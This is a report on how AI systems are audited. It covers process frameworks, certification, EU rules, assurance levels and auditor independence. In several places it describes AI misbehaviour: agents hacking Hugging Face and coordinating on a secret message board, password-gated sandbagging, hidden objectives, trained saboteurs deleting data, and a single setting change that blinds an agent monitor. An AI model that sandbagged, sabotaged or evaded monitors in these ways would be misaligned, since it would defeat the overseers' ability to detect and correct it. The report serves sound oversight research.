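| Scoping | Ask whom the product could affect, and how | Product requirements and declared principles; ethical review; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Interview the people involved and start listing possible failures | Maps of the people, the development process and the system; interview findings; review of earlier records |
| Artifact collection | Check that the development records exist | Checklist; datasheets for the data; model cards |
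| Testing | Try to cause the failures on the list | Test results; chart of each risk's likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and advise on launch | Final risk analysis; plan for reducing risks; design history file; summary report |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an imaginary consultancy. One client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. At the scoping stage, the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed customer. During mapping, the auditors begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. They realise that the booth could exclude some autistic people, and people from cultures where smiling in a formal photograph is unusual. They then learn from the datasheet that 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people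 aged 45 or under. After tests confirm that the detector works less well for some groups, the company could retrain it on more varied faces and leave the feature off until a customer turns it on.

The other client wants a tool that screens for child abuse. A missed case could end in a child's death, and a false alarm could separate a family. The audit might lead the company to cancel this project.

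Both clients are invented, so the examples explain the procedure but aren't evidence that it works in a real company. The procedure also doesn't specify which products to audit or how large a difference between groups is acceptable. If records are missing, the auditors may write them afterwards or ask the product team to do so, but these reconstructions are weaker evidence than records made at the time.

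Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors, despite their better access, share their employer's interests and could end up protecting its reputation.

### The Carnegie Mellon maturity ratings

The framework from Carnegie Mellon University is designed for outside assessors. Kim and colleagues wanted one set of criteria for comparing systems from different organisations.

The assessor first identifies people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and members of the communities the system affects. A responsibility matrix records how involved each role was at each lifecycle stage, so the assessor knows where to question each person most closely. In interviews, the assessor asks each person what someone in their role should consider at each stage and how they carried out those responsibilities. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents.

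Next, the assessor fills in a maturity matrix of 41 topics. Each topic gets one score for process, based on the interviews, and another for outcome, based on the collected material. Scores run from 1 (lagging) through 2 (basic) and 3 (intermediate) to 4 (industry-leading). One topic is whether the system fits the way people already work. The maker of the X-ray triage tool would score well on process if it had studied how radiologists order their queue and won their agreement to change it, but badly on outcome if the tool slowed them down.

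The lowest of the 82 scores determines the overall grade:

| Lowest score | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| The assessor could not score something for lack of access | 1: inadequate access |
| Lagging | 2: below baseline industry expectations |
| Basic | 3: meets the baseline, but without evidence of best practice |
| Intermediate or industry-leading | 4: meets best practice |

The final report also grades each stage separately and recommends improvements, which the assessor takes from the next level up in the matrix.

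Using the lowest score prevents a company from hiding a serious weakness behind strengths elsewhere. But it makes the overall grade very sensitive to individual judgements. Suppose a system deserves "basic" on everything, and the assessor wrongly gives "lagging" once in 100 scores. The probability of getting all 82 scores right is

0.99^82 = 0.44,

so the system has a 56% chance of receiving grade 2 instead of grade 3. A system with one lagging score also gets the same grade as a system with 82. A buyer should therefore read the individual scores.

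### The trial on two real systems

Two members of the research team tried the framework on two projects, interviewing 11 staff for one to two hours each. Four worked on a tool that tagged business documents at a large private firm. The other seven were involved in a system for allocating housing assistance at a public agency.

The interviews revealed problems that an accuracy test would not have found. The firm had pushed for the document tagger to show that it was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, an end user wanted concrete information about the model's effects but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on that system, and staff turnover had left gaps in knowledge of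 both projects.

Kim and colleagues also presented the framework to six outside experts in assurance, auditing or governance. Most found it complete and easy to learn, but three expected errors, for instance because assessors would judge the same practice differently. One thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and another could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance.

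The researchers call this evidence exploratory. They didn't collect the data, performance results or documentation of either system, so the trial tested only the process half of the framework. Under their own rules, a system whose outcomes can't be scored gets grade 1, so neither project could have earned a higher grade on this evidence. They also used the first project to design the matrix, so it wasn't an independent test of the matrix. That project had already ended, and mistakes are easier to find when everyone knows a project has failed. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the university centre that helped fund the research.

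According to Kim and colleagues, a proper test of effectiveness would be a randomised study lasting several years. It would compare organisations that use the framework with organisations that don't, and measure whether their systems improve.

### Certifying an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation decides which of its activities the system covers. It then assesses their risks and their effects on people, selects controls from a list in the standard, and justifies any it leaves out. It must also audit itself and correct any problems it finds.

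An outside certifier reads the documents first and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs. Without these rules, a certifier could undercut its competitors by sending an auditor who knew little about AI or by allowing too little time for the audit.

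An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can assess how a company manages its AI systems without measuring a model's error rate. For the triage tool, the auditor might confirm that the company has a procedure for setting accuracy targets, that it followed the procedure for its latest release, and that the right person approved the result. These checks don't establish whether 95% is a safe target. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers, therefore forbids them to let clients use the certification mark in a way that suggests a product has been certified.

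### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The AI system itself must also meet requirements, including accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Before selling it, the provider must complete a conformity assessment covering both the management system and the product.

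For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider does this assessment itself. It checks its procedures against the Act, examines the technical documentation and confirms that development followed that documentation. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, so the mark on a hiring tool may be based entirely on first-party evidence.

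Biometric systems need to be assessed by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant European standards. It examines the provider's management system and documentation, and can run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's.

AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, follows the product's existing assessment procedure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, clarifies that putting high-risk AI in such a product doesn't automatically require a notified body. The manufacturer can still rely on European standards instead if the product's own rules allow it.

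The same regulation postponed these duties. The European Commission proposed it in 2025, and legislators adopted it in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, the rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

One reason for the delay was a lack of standards. Authorities presume that a provider meets the matching legal requirements if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the others were still in development that month.

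EN 18286 covers quality management for AI providers in any sector (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). A company that follows the standard still has to show by other means that its product is accurate and robust. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't bring the same legal presumption as EN 18286, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard.

### How much a good process shows about one model

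The same people built the five triage models from the same data by the same procedure, changing only the random seed. A process assessor would therefore find almost identical records for all five, and couldn't tell from those records which model misses the most collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. However, the assessor might notice that nobody had tested the models on such patients and recommend doing so, and that testing would expose the difference.

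There is stronger evidence that bad development processes lead to failures than that good ones produce reliable systems. Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees traced failures in use to poor documentation and a lack of subject expertise, so correcting such weaknesses should prevent some failures. But a company with good documents doesn't necessarily have a good model. Raji and colleagues point to aviation, where development is auditable and there is about one accident per two million commercial flights. Aviation has many other safety practices, however, so it is hard to tell how much the audits contribute, as with safety cases. Raji and colleagues also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a sign that safety work is never finished, and separately warn that competing business interests can compromise standards.

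The value of a certificate to a buyer depends on how often companies with poor products obtain one. Suppose 70% of the triage tools on the market are good enough, and 90% of their makers hold a certificate. If 60% of the makers of inadequate tools also hold one, the probability that a certified company's tool is good enough is

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.78.

The certificate raised the hospital's confidence only from 70% to 78%. If just 10% of the makers of inadequate tools held one, its confidence would be 95%. A certifier would have to follow its clients' products for years to estimate these rates.

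Process assessment can answer questions that a product test can't. For example, an accuracy score would not have revealed that nobody wanted the document tagger. Process evidence can also remain useful after a model changes. Providers retired two of Facchini's four models within a year, but a management-system certificate can cover how a company handles successive versions. Such a certificate helps a hospital choose a long-term supplier, but the hospital still needs test results for the version it is about to install.

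### The case for independent certification of outcomes

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that certificates should cover what AI systems do for people after deployment. They base their argument partly on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't distinguish good products from bad ones. Suppose a hospital would pay £100,000 for a carefully built tool and £60,000 for a careless one. If it can't tell them apart and thinks each equally likely, it will offer £80,000. A careful company whose costs are £90,000 would lose money at that price, so it leaves the market. A credible certificate would let it charge £100,000, if careless companies couldn't easily get one too.

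The paper rates ten existing schemes, standards and tools. ISO/IEC 42001 scores "strong" for assurance and lifecycle coverage but "none" for impact and for market signalling. The market signalling score seems harsh, since companies advertise their certificates. The more important criticism is that an organisation could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's rules for high-risk AI and still sell a product that has no measurable benefit for anyone.

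Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose tiered certificates, with an independent body requiring stronger evidence of benefit at each higher tier. The triage tool might earn the lowest tier with test results and incident records. A higher tier could require a study showing that patients with collapsed lungs receive treatment sooner.

One objection is that the necessary measurements don't exist. The paper replies that developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which a certifier could standardise and verify. But much of this is evidence about model outputs, which the paper elsewhere calls inadequate, and it concedes that no widely adopted measures of benefit exist. Certifiers could therefore start on the lower tiers fairly soon, but they will need better measures for the higher tiers, which are the new part of the proposal.

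Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer the objection that this is a job for the law by saying that certification can operate while legislation catches up, and would supplement legal minimums. They take more seriously the possibility that buyers won't care, and want certificates built into purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks. Their precedent is SOC 2, a voluntary standard for auditing how service companies protect customer data, which spread because large customers began to demand it. This precedent shows how buyers can make a certificate common, but not whether the certified companies had fewer data breaches.

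## What external auditors examine and how much their conclusions can carry

External auditors read records and interview staff, as process assessors do, but they also test the systems themselves and may see material that a company doesn't show to customers. One example is an August 2026 investigation at OpenAI, in which researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. The investigation followed most of the steps of an audit, though it wasn't strictly one because its purpose was to understand a single incident rather than measure the company against set criteria.

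### From scope to report

An audit starts with an agreement on its scope. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many key events happened that week, but the first warning signs had appeared in late May.

An audit's conclusion can be correct for a narrow scope and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this happens. An auditor may examine a public chatbot and miss a riskier model that only the company's staff use, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For instance, a model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out when a program splits the task into many steps. A company may also protect its public service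 well but its stored model weights badly, and a thief who took them could run the model without the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, even if they test only some of its systems.

The auditor next needs criteria, which can come from laws, standards or the company's own published promises. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for frontier AI, and in September Krywko reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, so they can't adjust the criteria to fit. Auditors should still be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected.

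To collect evidence, two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts part of METR's account. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the material included about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments of files from the agents' secret message board. Three people could not read all that, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000. METR warned that these agents may have made errors nobody caught. Part of the evidence was reviewed by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model made by OpenAI, the company under investigation. METR found that this model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

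Auditors also need to talk to staff who can explain the records. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an auditor primarily needs access to people, and that one with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Chiodo adds that the audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team.

The company should be able to correct factual errors and supply missed evidence before the auditors publish. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document the company's responses, and suggest arbitration for remaining disputes. METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI gave feedback in addition to its redactions, and that the investigators then made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Readers can't tell from this disclosure whether a change of emphasis softened a finding.

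The final report should state the audit's scope and exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning. The company's board would normally get the full text and the public a redacted one. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies with the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which starts by reserving the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, because some details would help an attacker. A reasonable minimum is for the auditors to tell readers whether the redacted parts matter. METR did this, stating that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions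 except where the report noted it.

OpenAI published its own report on the incident the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so their report doesn't confirm OpenAI's.

### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What an auditor can do with it | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Measure how the system responds to chosen inputs, and repeat the test later | Behaviour that none of the queries triggers |
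| Model internals | Search for weaknesses using the weights, read the model's internal activity, retrain a copy | Risks from other models and from the surrounding software |
| Training data | Look for examples that could have taught a fault; check for leakage | What the model actually learned from the examples |
| Documents and logs | Compare the company's claims with its records; repeat its tests | Events that nobody recorded |
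| Staff | Learn how people made decisions in practice | Anything staff don't know or won't tell |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least the ability to query the system. Queries provide concrete evidence about the specific system, work for any type of model, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries alone are not enough. With access to the internals, auditors can mount stronger attacks, study how the model produces its answers, and fine-tune it to see what else it can do.

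Suppose a model hides a dangerous ability unless the prompt contains a password of nine lower-case letters. There are 26⁹, or about 5.4 trillion, possible passwords, so an auditor who tried 1,000 a second would need 172 years to try them all. An auditor who can retrain the model may not need the password. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that deliberately did badly on tests unless they received a password. Training such a model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance.

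The main objection to deeper access is security. Someone could steal the weights from an auditor, or an auditor who works for several companies could pass secrets between them. Privacy law and export controls may also restrict what an auditor can see. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, as advisers do when one company considers buying another. Secure hardware could let auditors test a model without seeing its weights, and without the company seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a version of this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

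These precautions address much of the objection, since OpenAI let outsiders examine very sensitive records at its offices. But they make audits slower and more expensive, and the company still controls the room where the auditors work.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how deep an audit went and what it can rule out.

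| Level | Time and access | What the auditors assume | What they can detect | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system; some internal information | The company's statements are largely true | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
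| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals; samples of logs and training data; internal documents; interviews | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; practice that departs from policy | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and training data; authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
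| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Well-studied cryptography is sound | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that staff followed the release rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

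In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-3 requires auditors to rule out hidden training runs by accounting for how the company used its computing power, which is technically hard to do well. It also requires an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself, and auditors paid by someone other than the company. AAL-4, which is modelled on the verification of arms-control treaties, would need cryptographic logging across the company's infrastructure, destructive tests on samples of its chips, and several audit teams with no shared dependencies. Governments would probably have to take part. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

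No auditor appears to have published a report declaring an AAL since then. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits by AVERI, a think tank set up to promote frontier AI auditing. The August investigation at OpenAI doesn't fit any level. Its access to internal transcripts went beyond what AAL-1 requires, but it covered one incident in six days, whereas AAL-2 requires months of work across a company.

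Brundage and colleagues base the levels on the access, time and methods that go into an audit, on the reasonable assumption that better inputs lead to more accurate conclusions. They also don't estimate error rates for the levels, such as how many serious faults an AAL-2 audit would miss.

### When findings should expire

Some findings go out of date faster than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or a serious incident should trigger a separate review, and software should continuously monitor the system's behaviour and settings. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so the company may replace the model before the report appears. There is no consensus yet on how much an AI system has to change before a finding should expire.

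Repairs can also make a finding out of date. In October, METR and Redwood reported flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring that could have hidden hundreds of actions by its agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws, but the auditors had not verified the fixes, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026). The audit was therefore good evidence only about the monitoring before the fixes.

### Blind audits of models with planted faults

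Researchers can measure how well auditors perform by planting a fault in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and then trained it not to reveal this objective.

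Three of the four teams that audited the model found the hidden objective. The teams used tests of the model's behaviour, tools for reading its internal activity, and analysis of its training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. That supports the case for giving auditors more than the ability to query a model, but with only one unsuccessful team, we can't tell whether access or skill made the difference. Even if the four teams were a random sample of auditors, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. All four teams examined the same model, so the result provides little evidence about other faults.

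Auditors who know that a model has a fault can't raise a false alarm, so Taylor and colleagues, mostly from the AI Security Institute, gave their auditors a mix of five models. Two were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities, and three were benign but had odd, harmless habits meant to attract suspicion. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, having missed a sandbagging model and accused all three benign ones. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they found the one they had missed, but two correct out of five was still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model. Retraining exposed the hidden abilities but sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

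A later experiment on an easier problem went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher with a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results and identified all five models correctly.

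The automated agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but these were hidden among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. All three saboteurs were "overt", meaning that nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing or to behave well when they suspected a test. The experiment therefore shows that Anthropic's audit can catch overt saboteurs, but not whether it would catch one trained to avoid detection.

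### Larger tests of automated auditors

Human auditors are expensive and can't repeat a blind test once they know the answer, whereas AI auditors can repeat it as often as researchers like. In 2025, an agent described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found seven of ten planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test with 56 models, all based on the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, in four models that differed in how they had learned the behaviour and how they had learned to deny it.

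The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each audited model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many fragments of text for the audited model to continue outside the chat format, where it might reveal things it had learned to deny in conversation. When Haiku had to write the fragments itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two-thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

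Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points, partly because noisy results can make an auditor pursue false leads. This seems to be evidence against Casper and colleagues' view, but only for these tools when a small model uses them. There were exceptions. In one model biased against AI regulation, for example, Haiku found the bias in one run out of 16 by chat alone and in eight with a tool that identifies concepts in the model's internal activity. The best query tools also needed more access than the ordinary chat window available to the public.

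Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the auditor would accuse a clean model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested this by giving a blind AI auditor transcripts from an unmodified Llama model. When the prompt forbade Llama to deny having a goal, the auditor concluded only 8% of the time that there was no hidden quirk. With two other prompts, it did so about half the time. It often invented a vague goal, such as keeping users engaged, so an accusation from such an auditor is weak evidence until someone confirms it.

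AI auditors do better when they have a record of what an agent did and a definition of misconduct. Hall and Thompson gave several models logs that human reviewers had already labelled. When set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent logs, the strongest models caught nearly all the cheating on tests and about 80% of the sandbagging. Suppose 10 of 1,000 logs contain sandbagging. The auditor would catch eight and also flag about 50 innocent logs, so people would have to check about 58 logs to confirm eight cases. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet suitable where catching almost every case is vital. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs.

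### Where these detection rates apply

A detection rate measured in one test applies most directly to audits with the same kind of fault, auditor, tools and time limit. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending only on how the researchers had trained the models. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared 19 small models with planted quirks. A common tool for reading a model's internal activity tended to reveal the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Training that damages a model's general knowledge may therefore make an auditing tool look worse than it is.

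Some planted faults also appear only weakly in a model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 smaller AuditBench models. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in response to more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. An auditor who reports nothing unusual about one of the other six has not necessarily done a bad job.

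Natural faults could be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model, which may make a planted fault easier to detect. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about it in writing, so auditors lose a clue that a model with its own reasons for underperforming might provide. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) states that it is unclear whether auditing tools that help in these experiments would also help with behaviour that arises naturally.

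None of these experiments planted a fault in a company's records, its security or its account of how it used its computers. Their results therefore apply to the part of an audit that tests models, and hardly at all to the interviews and document checks that distinguish AAL-2 from AAL-1. Researchers could also test those parts, for example by inserting a false approval into release records and seeing whether the auditors notice.

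The most relevant detection rate for the model tests would come from the system under audit. The developer could plant several faults in copies of the model, as Anthropic did with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and mix those copies with clean ones. The auditors could then publish how many faults they found and how many clean copies they wrongly flagged as faulty, alongside their verdict on the real model.

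## Auditor independence, legal duties and what follows an adverse finding

An auditor who finds a serious fault still has to report it, and the company then has to fix it. When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to soften the report. Blind audits of models with planted faults measure only how well auditors find faults, so evidence on reporting and repair has to come from elsewhere, including audits of factories and hiring software.

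### How payment and selection shape findings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they sold. If one agency refused a bank the top grade, the bank could go to another, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recount in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Agencies that wanted repeat business had a reason to be lenient, and investors relied on top grades for securities backed by risky mortgages.

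Shopping around can mislead buyers even when every auditor is honest. Suppose a triage tool is inadequate, but an honest auditor would still pass it 20% of the time by chance. If the company privately commissions three independent audits, the probability that at least one is favourable is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.49.

A company that commissions several audits can publish one and withhold the others. If it had to register each audit before the work began, buyers would notice the missing reports.

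In frontier AI, developers do most of the evaluation themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that carried them out and paid for them. Of the 519 evaluations it maps, 68% were internal and about 166 were external. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. This funding is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that anyone softened a finding.

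Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators are also under pressure to favour dramatic tests, because alarming discoveries about new models attract attention. Changing who pays for evaluations would not remove this bias. Leicht would separate the firms that sell evaluations from the groups that campaign to make them compulsory.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from a two-year experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state already required many plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

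The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under new rules, while the other 240 kept the old system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant under the new rules. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Independent engineers then remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

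Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

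The researchers changed the assignment, the payment and the rechecks together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Adopting only central payment might achieve much less.

The design would transfer best to products such as triage tools and hiring software, because these have many makers and a second team can recalculate an error rate from the same data. A regulator could charge every maker a fee, assign the auditors and recheck a sample of the audits.

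These measures would be harder to apply to frontier AI developers. There are few such developers and few qualified auditors, so random assignment could send a team without the right skills. A recheck would require the developer to keep the exact version of the system that the first team tested. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could close a plant, but frontier AI has no generally accepted audit criteria.

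Auditors also need the ability to find faults. Gujarat's auditors could have measured the pollution correctly with standard equipment. In Taylor and colleagues' blind test, however, the auditors misjudged most of the models even though they had no reason to lie, so paying them differently would not have helped.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with continuing access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants these evaluators to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand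 His Models*. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later made a similar commitment.

An earlier trial shows that working inside a company can help evaluators find flaws. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the system that monitors its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so monitoring missed that activity. METR said the flaw would have been very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

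The main objection is capture, where overseers come to serve the interests of those they oversee. Kalkar and colleagues see early signs of it in the move towards embedding, because the company controls the terms. They also note that evaluators and company staff often share social circles and beliefs about AI risk. Anthropic has since worked with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, so a company under evaluation is helping to create evaluators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the AI race.

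Amodei's precedent is banking, where some government supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. The precedent is mixed, since the finance professor David Beim found in a 2009 review of supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that its staff were too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

Charnock and colleagues reply that careful terms for evaluators can limit capture. Evaluators could rotate between companies, disclose conflicts of interest, and wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. The evaluators' colleagues outside the company could review the findings, and the evaluators would keep editorial control of their reports.

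These safeguards would reduce the influence of friendships and future jobs, but the company would still choose its evaluators and could decline to renew the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication, which would defeat much of the purpose. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its government supervisor. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed embedded evaluators among five elements that AI legislation should contain. A law would address the objection better than a voluntary promise if it also took the choice of evaluator away from the company.

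### Who needs an audit as of December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord has four layers. Each company sets up internal safety controls, has an internal team monitor risks, brings in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work, and has an independent board committee oversee the findings and the response. The accord is voluntary, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that it was described as "morally binding".

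The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The audit has no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor in December and receive no findings for a year.

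The accord also doesn't define who may carry out the assessment or what independence requires. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. A firm might even assess controls it had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points open.

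Several US states have passed laws on AI auditing, which Kalkar and colleagues compare:

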